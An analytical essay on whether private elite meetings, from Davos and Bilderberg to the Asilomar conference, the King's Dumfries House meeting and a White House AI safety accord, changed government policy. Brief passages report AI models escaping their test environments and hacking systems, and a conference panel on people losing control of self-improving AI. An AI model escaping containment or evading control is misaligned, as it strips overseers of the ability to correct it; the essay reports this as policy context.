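The World Economic Forum helped found the short-lived NETmundial Initiative, but its better-known successes are three international bodies first announced publicly at its annual meeting in Davos: the UN Global Compact, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic vaccine coalition CEPI. Gavi already had a board, a staff and most of its early money when it was announced there. Davos contributed somewhat more to CEPI, and may have contributed a great deal to the Global Compact. The Forum has also helped at least two governments write voluntary guidance on AI, but through a permanent office rather than the January meeting.

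### Who pays and who meets whom

Klaus Schwab, a business professor in Geneva, founded the Forum in 1971 to help European companies catch up with American management methods. Politicians soon came too, and it became the World Economic Forum in 1987. Nobody can attend without an invitation. According to McKinsey's *What is Davos?*, delegates from 130 countries came in January 2026, including about 400 senior political leaders and more than 800 chief executives and chairs.

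Companies pay most of the bill for Davos. *Inside Davos' pricey power club* (Lake, 2026) put annual membership at about $75,000 to $758,000, plus up to $35,000 for each delegate. Companies that pay more get places on panels and invitations to closed discussions with officials. People from governments and campaign groups usually attend free.

Delegates meet in three settings. The Forum's staff control the official programme, which includes closed sessions and speeches that anyone can watch online. Private meetings between delegates leave no public record unless someone announces a result. Outside the security fence, companies and governments rent shops and hotel rooms for side events that the Forum does not run. In 2026 Microsoft and McKinsey were among the companies that spent up to $1 million each to sponsor the venue where US officials were based.

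The private meetings at Davos can have quick results. On 21 January 2026 President Trump met Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, there and then dropped his threat of tariffs on eight European countries in a dispute over Greenland. But Trump could make that decision himself, and he could have talked to Rutte somewhere else. This was ordinary diplomacy that happened to take place at Davos, so it is weak evidence of what an informal elite meeting can do.

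### Three famous launches

On 31 January 1999 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, proposed to executives at Davos "a global compact of shared values and principles". Companies would promise to respect standards on human rights, labour and the environment. The UN started the programme in New York in July 2000 with about 50 companies, and more than 20,000 have since joined. They report on their own progress, and their promises are not legally binding.

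The idea and the standards came from outside the Forum. Annan's staff wrote the speech and took the standards from texts that governments had already accepted, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Annan had also been seeking closer ties with business for some time, and had issued a joint statement with the International Chamber of Commerce in February 1998. But Georg Kell, who worked on the speech and later ran the Compact, recalled that Annan's team had not planned a programme and built one only because executives responded so well. The Compact is a level 3 outcome with a documented link to Davos, although the claim that it would not exist without the executives' response there rests mainly on Kell's memory.

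| Body | Where people worked out the idea | Early money | What happened at Davos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Compact | Annan's office, 1998–99 | Voluntary contributions from governments | Annan proposed it, January 1999 |
| Gavi | Bellagio and Seattle, 1999 | $750 million from the Gates Foundation | Public launch, January 2000 |
| CEPI | A journal article in 2015, then talks and working groups in 2016 | $460 million from three governments and two foundations | Early talks, January 2016; public launch, January 2017 |

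Gavi, which helps poor countries buy vaccines for children, has a much weaker connection to Davos. *Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance* (Gómez and Atun, 2013) traces Gavi's origins from a World Bank summit in 1998, through a dinner with Bill Gates, to a conference in March 1999 at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy. The foundation credits the 34 participants at that conference with creating Gavi.

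Tim Evans, then at the Rockefeller Foundation, gave a less flattering account in the foundation's *The Long Road to Consensus*. He remembered a stalemate between people who wanted a $10 million project with an office in Geneva and people who thought the job would take billions. The participants still set up a temporary board, which met in Seattle that July. According to the minutes, GAVI's *Meeting of the Proto-Board* (1999), fewer than 30 people settled the alliance's mission, the membership of its permanent board and its staff budget. They also planned a fund to buy vaccines and expected to launch the alliance publicly in early 2000. The permanent board approved their recommendations in October (GAVI, 1999).

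The money was also promised before Davos. The Gates Foundation's *The GAVI Campaign* (2021), a grant record, dates the $750 million commitment to December 1999. Evans recalled that Gates's father had promised it the night before the Seattle meeting, and that an adviser to Norway's prime minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had agreed by telephone to add $250 million. Evans must have misremembered some of this, because Stoltenberg did not become prime minister until March 2000, and the summary of the Seattle minutes mentions neither sum.

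Gavi's board held its second meeting at Davos on 31 January 2000, and the public launch followed that afternoon. By then the alliance had existed for six months and had received $175 million from the Gates Foundation, according to GAVI (2000). Gavi's *How an Audacious Idea Led to a Healthier Generation* also describes Davos as the place of the announcement and begins the story long before it. The claim that Davos created Gavi therefore fails a hoop test. Gavi is a level 3 outcome with a documented link to the meetings at Bellagio and Seattle, which were also private but far smaller. The publicity at Davos may have attracted other donors, but the Seattle group had planned a public launch without tying it to the Forum.

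CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, falls between the other two. It funds the development of vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics but offer companies little profit. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, a promising vaccine had existed for years, but no company had taken it through human trials. In July 2015 three medical scientists, Stanley Plotkin, Adel Mahmoud and Jeremy Farrar, proposed an international fund for such vaccines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Officials, companies and donors discussed the proposal at Davos in January 2016, and working groups spent the rest of the year turning it into a plan.

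CEPI launched at Davos in January 2017 with money from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Other national governments and the European Commission have since funded it, according to *A Global Perspective of Childhood Vaccinations*. In January 2020 CEPI was among the first funders of vaccines against COVID-19.

The article shows that the idea did not start at Davos. The 2016 discussion may still have saved time, because the plan needed vaccine makers, ministers and donors to agree, and many of them were there. But the main donors had little need to be introduced to each other. Farrar himself ran the Wellcome Trust, and Norway and the Gates Foundation had worked together on Gavi for years. CEPI rates level 3 with a plausible link to Davos, and the meeting's most likely effect was to speed up CEPI's creation.

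### What companies get for the fee

Vaccine funds have been launched at Davos, but companies probably pay so much to attend for other reasons. In *Is Davos More Than a Boondoggle?*, Fuchs, Leue and Rose (2025) tested whether companies profit from going. They compiled a list of 11,007 people who attended between 2009 and 2018 and matched it with data on about 2,700 large listed companies, 516 of which had sent someone at least once. They compared each company's results in the years it attended with those in the years it didn't, after removing changes that affected its whole country or industry.

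Attending Davos made no detectable difference to a company's annual share returns or, in general, to its credit rating, though first-time attenders gained about a seventh of one step on a 21-step rating scale. On the days of the meeting, the shares of attending companies did about 0.2 per cent worse than those of other companies.

This is weaker evidence that the fee is wasted than it sounds. The central estimate for annual returns was a loss of 1.5 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 4.4 points to a gain of about 1.4. The study could not have detected a gain of a tenth of a point, which for a company worth $50 billion would be $50 million, many times the cost of attending.

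Fuchs and colleagues found that companies at Davos scored 1.7 points higher on a 100-point rating of social conduct, which covers areas such as human rights and the treatment of workers. They took this as a sign that the meeting benefits people outside the companies. It could also mean the companies got better at describing what they did, since such ratings depend partly on what companies disclose.

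The study did not measure government actions, and its method would miss some effects of lobbying. If drug company executives at Davos persuaded a minister to relax a rule for the whole industry, their competitors at home would gain just as much, so a comparison between the two groups would show no benefit from attending. Favours to a single company would be easier to detect. An earlier version of the study, Fuchs, Rose and Schmidt (2020), found that attendance did not benefit companies more in years when more senior officials from the Group of 20 came. This is weak evidence against the view that companies buy political favours there.

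### Studies of the Forum's influence on ideas

Davos might influence governments more gradually, by changing which problems leaders discuss and which solutions they consider reasonable. In *Discreet Power*, Garsten and Sörbom looked for this kind of influence during about four years of intermittent fieldwork, including three Davos meetings from 2011 to 2013. They interviewed staff, funders and participants, but the Forum did not always let them in, so they spent a good deal of time in lobbies and bars.

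Garsten and Sörbom had better luck at a café in town, where they had lunch with the president of an association of about 200 companies. For the next few days the waiters kept the table for them without being asked. Being seen with the president had given them a little of his importance, which helped them understand why people want to be associated with the Forum. He told them that the Forum was "not a locus for decision making; it is an idea distributor".

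Garsten and Sörbom call the Forum's power "discretionary governance", meaning that the Forum and its members use their own judgement to promote certain problems and solutions, in ways that escape democratic control. Their evidence is good on how the Forum attracts people and presents itself as a place to solve the world's problems, but much weaker on whether governments act differently as a result. Graz thought no researcher could trace that link.

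Markus Giesler and Ela Veresiu made a more specific accusation in *Creating the Responsible Consumer* (2014). They followed the Forum's initiatives on poverty, the environment, health and personal finance over several years, and argued that participants repeatedly turned public problems into private duties in four steps. On the environment, participants would first blame the damage more on shoppers' choices than on industry or weak laws. Experts would then lend their authority to this view, companies would sell green products that let people act on it, and shoppers would come to see the problem as theirs to solve. Fuchs and colleagues summarize the paper as concluding that the Forum reinforced the world's problems by shifting the burden to consumers.

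If this is right, Davos may have influenced policy by making regulation seem less necessary. But the study was about how people come to see themselves as responsible consumers, not about rules that governments weakened or abandoned. The pattern also has exceptions. Executives at Davos have repeatedly called for a price on carbon emissions, which only governments can impose.

### Bilderberg and the heyday of elite forums

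Such clubs may have influence in some periods and not in others. *The rise and fall of private advocacy forums* (Ballor and Pitteloud, 2025), an article in the *Socio-Economic Review*, uses the private archives of business associations and executives to study business leaders who wanted free trade and protection for foreign investment. In the 1950s and 1960s, these leaders worked mainly through national business federations, which governments formally consulted. The federations had to satisfy farmers' allies, small firms and protected industries as well as exporters. By the 1970s, many executives found the federations too slow and started smaller clubs, which multiplied in the 1980s.

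The most successful club was the European Round table of Industrialists. Étienne Davignon and François-Xavier Ortoli, both members of the European Commission, helped set it up in 1983 with 16 heads of large companies. The commission met with it regularly while preparing the single European market, and historians widely credit it with helping to create that market. The executives were few enough to agree, and they had direct access to the people drafting the laws. Small businesses and trade unions did not have the same access.

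Some people these clubs recruited were less impressed. Paul Jolles, the chairman of Nestlé, received so many invitations that he asked for a list explaining what each organisation was for. A Swiss banker complained in 1987 that membership of one institute was expensive and that its findings would be easy to get elsewhere.

Ballor and Pitteloud think the clubs have lost influence since the 2008 financial crisis, as voters turned against free trade and a few very rich executives began dealing with presidents directly. Their evidence for the decline is weaker than their evidence for the rise, because business archives typically stay closed for 30 years and they had to rely on public sources for the period after the mid-1990s. Their conclusion is about trade and investment, and a club could lose influence there but still have it on technology, where officials are less sure what they want.

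The Bilderberg meeting has the most sinister reputation of these clubs but one of the weakest records of shaping policy. Since 1954 it has brought together politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America, recently about 130 at a time. They meet under the Chatham House Rule, take no votes and issue no policy statement. Davignon, who chaired it, said in 2009 that Bilderberg had helped to create the euro, but central bankers and governments had spent years preparing the currency in official committees, so Bilderberg's contribution is unproven. Research cited by Ballor and Pitteloud found many ties between the club and foreign policy officials under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama, and few or none in Trump's first administration. Such ties give participants an opportunity to influence policy, but do not show that anyone used it. AI has been on the published agenda in recent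 years, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind attended in 2023. There is no sign that any government took a policy on AI from the discussion.

### AI and cybersecurity at the Forum

The Forum's influence is easier to trace than Bilderberg's because the Forum runs permanent bodies that publish documents. In 2017 it opened the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco, where staff work with governments and companies on model policies for new technologies. The centre's clearest success is a set of guidelines for officials buying AI systems, which the British government published in June 2020. Their advice includes assessing the data a system will need, avoiding software whose workings nobody can explain and avoiding dependence on one supplier. The text names the centre as a partner in writing it. This is a documented level 2 outcome, though the guidelines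 are not binding and the government would probably have issued something similar without the Forum.

Singapore has used both the centre and the annual meeting. In January 2019 a minister went to Davos to release the country's voluntary framework for companies that use AI. Singapore's data protection commission had written it at home, so Davos provided only the publicity, as it had for Gavi. A year later Singapore returned with a second edition and a questionnaire for companies to check their own practices. It had developed the questionnaire with the Forum's centre, which makes this another documented level 2 outcome.

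In both countries, officials worked with the Forum's employees over many months on a text the government had already decided it wanted. This was closer to a ministry hiring a consultant than to an informal conversation. The AI Governance Alliance, which the Forum set up in 2023 for companies, governments and researchers, has a much broader remit. It has published many reports on the safe use of AI, but there is no clear case of a government turning one into a rule.

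The Forum's cybersecurity work has had more effect on policing than on law. The Forum announced a Centre for Cybersecurity at Davos in 2018. One of the centre's projects, the Cybercrime Atlas, pools companies' research on criminal networks and passes it to the police. Interpol listed the Atlas among its private partners in a 2024 operation in Africa that led to about 1,000 arrests. The Atlas is a level 3 outcome. It may well be useful, but it required no government to change its policy.

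AI was one of the main subjects at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic, discussed on stage what would happen once machines matched human abilities. Hassabis said that somewhat slower progress would give society more time to prepare but would require coordination. The session did not produce a plan for that coordination.

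Amodei also attacked the US government's recent decision to make it easier for Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He had a good chance to persuade the people responsible, because the president and several cabinet members were in Davos that week. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was also there and wanted the sales to go ahead. The government did not reverse its decision during the meeting, and no government text is known to cite either this exchange or the session with Hassabis as a reason for acting. The AI discussions of January 2026 therefore rate level 1.

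## Did conferences that issued AI principles affect governments?

The AI sessions at Davos in January 2026 produced no text for a government to adopt. The organisers of some other private meetings on AI have deliberately produced one. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017, and King Charles III hosted industry leaders in Scotland in September 2026. The Puerto Rico conference led to research funding, and California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in a non-binding resolution. There is little sign that either conference changed what any government required of AI companies. The King's guests published their principles on 4 December 2026, so their effect cannot yet be judged.

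### Puerto Rico, 2015

In January 2015 several dozen people spent a long weekend in San Juan discussing how AI might develop and what could go wrong. They included Demis Hassabis, who had sold his company, DeepMind, to Google the year before; the entrepreneur Elon Musk; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom also attended. He had argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that people might lose control of machines much cleverer than themselves, an idea many AI researchers then dismissed as science fiction. The organizers kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House Rule so that guests could discuss the idea without worrying about headlines.

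Participants signed an open letter calling for research on how to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and the organisers attached a paper listing research priorities. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it. The letter contained no specific request to governments.

Musk promised the institute $10 million a few days after the letter appeared. The institute invited proposals based on the priorities paper, received nearly 300, and in July 2015 divided about $7 million among 37 research teams. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million of this because there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. The grant programme is a level 3 outcome with a documented link to the conference. Musk had warned publicly about AI since 2014 and might have paid for such research anyway, but the conference gave him an organisation to run the programme and a group of respected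 scientists willing to apply.

An effect on policy is much harder to find. In October 2016, after a series of public workshops, the White House published a report on preparing for AI. It concluded that the danger of superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy.

The grants may have affected governments later, through researchers who went on to work in them. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for an AI policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge. Jade Leung, who researched AI governance at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. This route fits Haas's account, in which experts take government posts and bring their views with them. But other donors soon gave the field far more than the 2015 programme had, so Leung and others like her might well have had the same careers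 without it.

### How 23 principles survived a vote

In January 2017 the institute held its second conference at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on precautions for gene splicing in 1975. More than 100 people came, again by invitation. This time the organisers wanted a list of principles.

The organisers collected reports on AI from universities, companies, governments and non-profit groups, and condensed the recommendations into a draft list. They sent it to the guests before the conference and revised it using their comments. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and suggested new wording. The organisers then surveyed everyone and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of attendees supported. Of the 23 that remained, five were about research, 13 about ethics and values, and five about longer-term issues such as superintelligence. The signatories included Hassabis,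 Musk, Russell and Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI.

The 90 per cent rule made the list credible as a common view, but also vague. If 100 people answered the survey, any 11 could remove a principle. A proposal that would have cost one large company money, or forced a choice between two schools of research, had little chance of being adopted. For example, the surviving principle on human control is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". An engineer at a company that delegated nearly every decision to AI could have agreed to it, provided that a human had chosen to delegate them.

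The biologists of 1975 also agreed almost unanimously, but on specific precautions. The AI researchers, like the geoengineering researchers of 2010, had no moratorium to end and no official committee waiting for their advice.

### California, the OECD and the European Union

In the summer of 2018, both chambers of California's legislature adopted a resolution supporting all 23 principles as guiding values for developing AI and for related public policy. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the State Assembly, introduced it. Such resolutions are not binding and do not go to the governor for signature. The text names the conference's principles, so this is a level 2 outcome with a documented link, and it is the clearest result the principles have had in any government.

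The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, produced a more important set of principles in May 2019. Forty-two governments adopted them, and the Group of 20 endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. The OECD principles overlap with the Asilomar list on safety, transparency, accountability and human rights. AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime" under the Asilomar principles, and robust, secure and safe "throughout their entire lifecycle" under the OECD's.

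The resemblance is weak evidence that the OECD borrowed from Asilomar, so the link rates no higher than "asserted." By 2019 researchers in Zurich had counted 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, and most of them covered similar ground. Japan's communications minister had also proposed principles for AI development to her Group of Seven counterparts in April 2016, nine months before the Asilomar conference, and her list already included transparency, safety and accountability. The OECD list also omits Asilomar's most distinctive principles, which concern superintelligence, self-improving systems and existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

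The connection to the European Union is easier to trace. In 2018 AI4People, a group led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, compared six sets of principles, including Asilomar's, and condensed them into five principles. The European Commission's expert group on AI drew on this work for its ethics guidelines of April 2019. The experts included Floridi and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Another member, Francesca Rossi of IBM, had received a grant from the institute's 2015 programme. EU legislators cited the guidelines in the preamble to the AI Act, the binding law they adopted in 2024.

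Asilomar was therefore one of many sources for the expert group's guidelines, which the preamble to the AI Act mentions. The guidelines left out most of Asilomar's particular concerns. The expert group put superintelligence in a footnote and added that many people thought such worries unrealistic. A fair rating for the guidelines is level 2 with a plausible link, and there is no good reason to think the AI Act would have been different without the conference.

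### What the signatories' companies did next

Even if governments ignored the principles, the signatories might have followed them. The eighteenth principle is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", but it does not specify who should avoid it.

Google promised in June 2018 not to design AI for weapons, but the Asilomar principles probably had little to do with it, because the promise followed a revolt by employees over a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar principles, co-wrote the post announcing the change and argued in it that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons. That December it began working with the defence company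 Anduril on systems to stop drones.

This does not prove that either company broke the principle, since a company can work for an army without building weapons that select their own targets. But the principle did not stop them from moving closer to military work when their governments and competitors did.

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons before the Asilomar conference. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, more than ten years of talks have produced agreement on core principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The underlying question is whether new regulation is needed and, if so, whether it should be legally binding.

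Another Asilomar principle was that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Companies have cooperated to some extent. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research. But in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax some of its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful models for six months. That same month he incorporated xAI, a new company to build such models.

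### Dumfries House, September 2026

The King's meeting took place on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House, his charity's headquarters, a country house in Ayrshire. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that holds private discussions among European and US leaders, organised it. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the King was convening about 30 senior people from the AI industry and that ministers were also invited.

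The guests included Hassabis, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar and British AI minister Kanishka Narayan, according to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026). Buckingham Palace also expected someone from Anthropic. A royal official had told Politico that the King would listen and not offer his own views. But in his opening remarks, the King called the development of AI "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and asked whether people needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late".

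The guests arrived during a public disagreement over whether to slow AI development. Five days earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that companies must improve their models more slowly. CP24's *King Charles to host AI leaders after dire warnings from researchers* (2026) reported that President Trump rejected the idea the next day and that a Chinese state tabloid called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at Beijing. Huang had also criticised the calls for a slowdown. At Dumfries House he said that each company should hold back a product that was not safe enough and keep working on it, as companies had always done.

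Ditchley then held confidential discussions through the autumn to work out the text. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) reports that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, along with people from government, universities and charities. The King marked the publication on 4 December with a reception at Buckingham Palace, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended.

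### What the ten principles contain

The first principle is that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", and the second is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Others concern sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly, the environment, fulfilling work, and education for the young and the disadvantaged. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) noted that most of the principles are broad statements few people would dispute.

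Both sides of the September argument could accept the principle on prudence, because Amodei might take it to mean slowing down and Huang might take it to mean testing a product before selling it. The Asilomar survey had also favoured wording that people who disagreed could accept. At Dumfries House, however, the principles were chosen through private negotiation, and no voting rule is known.

The principle on human control is headed "human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) took this to mean that humans must always be in control of the technology. The heading is weaker than that, because a hospital could let an AI system make decisions by itself and still name a doctor who would answer for them. The detailed text goes further in one respect. According to Politico's account as relayed by Thesis9, it calls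 for a right of appeal to a person whenever AI plays a part in the gravest decisions about health, justice, education or security. This is specific enough for a journalist to check whether a company's product allows it.

ABC News reported that, under the guidelines, developers must also address the technology's unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". Neither the published headings nor the press accounts of the details include a threshold at which a company should stop or a test it should pass before proceeding.

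| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | OECD, 2019 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe and secure throughout a system's working life, verifiably where feasible | Robust, secure and safe throughout its life | Safe, honest and transparent by design |
| Human control | Humans choose whether and how to delegate decisions | Safeguards suited to the context, such as capacity for human determination | Human accountability where stakes are ultimate, with appeal to a person |
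| Sharing the gains | Benefits for as many people as possible | Inclusive growth and well-being | Fair sharing of benefits and burdens |
| Existential risk | Planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact | Absent | Developers must address it |
| Autonomous weapons | Avoid an arms race | Absent | Not among the ten headings |
| Self-improving AI | Strict safety and control measures | Absent | Not among the ten headings |

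Companies face no penalty for ignoring the Dumfries House principles, and no organisation is responsible for checking compliance. Ditchley said that the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system". *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Hassabis praising the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values. Focusing on values may be sensible if someone else is writing the rules, but it also suits a company that would prefer not to have any rules.

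It is also unclear how far the companies have committed themselves. Thesis9 said they had put their names to the principles, but Ditchley's announcement credits their staff with contributing to the text and lists no signatories. In the same announcement, OpenAI's George Osborne "welcomed" the principles. If the companies regard the text as a pledge, it is a level 3 outcome that came directly from the meeting. Otherwise, it is level 1 until a government uses it.

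Supporters of such texts reasonably argue that they have some force, because a campaigner or regulator can quote a principle back at a company that endorsed it in front of a head of state. This works only if the principle is clear enough for people to tell when a company has broken it, and while the right to appeal to a human is that clear, prudence hardly is.

### Protests and data centres

Before the meeting, campaigners wrote "AI? Eh naw" (roughly, "AI? Er, no") in giant letters on the beach at Prestwick, Ayrshire, according to Geo News' *King Charles faces bold AI backlash* (2026).

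Two months later, on 14 November, a larger protest showed what many Scottish opponents of AI want. Thousands of people marched in Edinburgh against plans for data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. The organisers' objections also apply to the King's meeting, although the march was not about that. *Scotland's Data Centre Boom* (Vračar, 2026) reported that developers had proposed more than 20 centres in Scotland, and that the coalition behind the march calculated they would need twice Scotland's peak electricity demand. The coalition said that decisions about data centres "should be led by the people, not by big tech profits", and called for a pause on expansion, proper studies of the effects and public consultation.

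The Dumfries House text includes a warning that data centres built without involving local communities, or at the expense of the environment, might not be sustainable environmentally or politically. Protests may have encouraged the drafters to include this, but so may widespread opposition to data centres and the King's decades of environmental campaigning. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, written for the King's charity, called the framework "environmentally conscious". The warning falls far short of the pause the marchers wanted, and they had no part in the confidential discussions between companies and invited experts.

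### Burnham's plan for the Group of 20

A separate British government plan could produce something firmer. On 30 November, four days before the reception, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might escape human control and that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement. He wants leaders to ratify it at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to Thesis9, which cited Politico, he has also warned that waiting until then would be too slow.

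Burnham set out this plan before the principles appeared, so their publication cannot have caused it. The King's September meeting could have contributed, since Burnham's AI minister attended and people from government helped draft the principles. But Amodei and others had begun warning publicly before it took place, and their warnings would explain Burnham's concern equally well. Nothing published so far connects his plan to the meeting.

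Better evidence may appear during 2027. The link would be documented if a draft of the agreement included a right to appeal to a human in the same areas as the Dumfries House text, and government papers showed that officials had taken the right from that text. Another general statement in favour of safe and accountable AI would be weak evidence, because the Group of 20 already endorsed one in 2019. Britain would also need the consent of governments that the King's guests did not represent. The United States and China have the leading AI companies, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown.

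### The Curve

Some organisers do not try to issue principles. The Curve is a yearly conference in Berkeley, California, run by the non-profit Golden Gate Institute for AI. The October 2026 conference brought together a few hundred AI researchers, executives, safety campaigners, funders, politicians and journalists, according to *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, a guest post on the organiser's site (Pariser, 2026). Much of the conference was held under the Chatham House Rule.

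One panel discussed how to monitor and stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. The Asilomar signatories had agreed in 2017 that such systems must be subject to strict safety and control measures. The panel began with a scenario in which people gradually lost control of the process during 2027, and most people Pariser spoke to seemed to find the timing believable. After hearing a competitor's safety plan, a friend of his at a major AI company told him that every company had a plan for the next 14 months but "nobody has a reasonable plan after that".

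This anonymous remark to a friend doesn't establish what the wider industry thinks, but it is franker than anything in the published principles. A company would be unlikely to include it in a statement that its competitors and a prime minister would read. Privacy also makes the conference's influence hard to trace. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, took part in one session, so ideas from the Curve could reach legislation through him or his staff. No government action is known to have come from the 2026 conference, which rates level 1.

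## Have private dinners and closed-door meetings changed AI policy?

The guests at Dumfries House and the Curve relied on someone in government to take up their ideas. At other private meetings on AI, executives and researchers have spoken directly to a president, a prime minister or a roomful of senators, but the results have still been mostly voluntary. A conversation at a White House state dinner in September 2026 probably led to a safety accord that six technology companies signed five days later, but the accord carries no penalties. Rishi Sunak's meeting with three company chiefs in 2023 may have hastened the creation of Britain's AI institute. Closed Senate forums that year led to a plan that Congress mostly did not carry out. Congress later passed binding laws on TikTok and on intimate images published without consent, both subjects that such meetings had covered, but each law has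 at most a weak link to a meeting.

News reports of private meetings often fail to distinguish between access, agreement and enforceable change. An executive who dines with a president has access. People at a meeting reach an agreement when they commit themselves to something. Enforceable change requires a rule that a court or agency can apply to someone unwilling to follow it.

### From a state dinner to a signed accord

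On 24 September 2026 President Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The guests included the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea for the accord to that dinner, where Zuckerberg had been talking to Johnson rather than Trump.

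Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, combined Gold's account with one from Politico. After the dinner, Zuckerberg spoke to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles that executives could bring to their next meeting with Trump. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support for it. Politico's five sources described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

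The meeting was a lunch at the White House on 29 September. *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 31 people had accepted invitations, including Vice President Vance and Trump's chief of staff. That day Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four steps that companies should take when they train and deploy the most advanced models. First, they should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use, and watch for risks from cyberattacks, biological agents and chemicals. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside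 auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company acts on them.

The signatories were Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had, however, joined a set of voluntary safety commitments that President Biden obtained in July 2023, and people from both companies later contributed to the Dumfries House principles.

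The accord contained little that was new for the companies. The 2023 commitments already included internal and external testing before a model's release, and in 2024 OpenAI had put a board safety committee in charge of overseeing releases. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. One passage did respond to recent incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models got out of their test environments. In it, the companies undertook to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

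The accord is a level 3 outcome. Its link to the lunch is documented, since the executives signed it that day and Trump published the signatures. Its link to the dinner is only plausible, because it rests on anonymous sources and nobody has published the drafts. The two newsrooms cite eight sources between them, but some may be the same people, and several may have heard the story from the same colleague. The account is still believable because it is detailed and gives much of the credit to someone whose company declined to comment to Politico.

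Without the dinner, the companies would probably have signed something similar before long. The incidents had put them under pressure, and elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Trump already favoured letting the industry police itself. The executives also did not depend on a dinner for access. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports the president.

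Zuckerberg's draft probably mattered more than the dinner. A lunch for 31 people with no text to discuss could easily have produced only speeches. As Kingdon's theory predicts, Zuckerberg had an advantage because he had a finished proposal when politicians suddenly wanted one, and it required no legislation.

### After the signing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He told reporters he was thinking of appointing a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety and would soon name an official to take charge.

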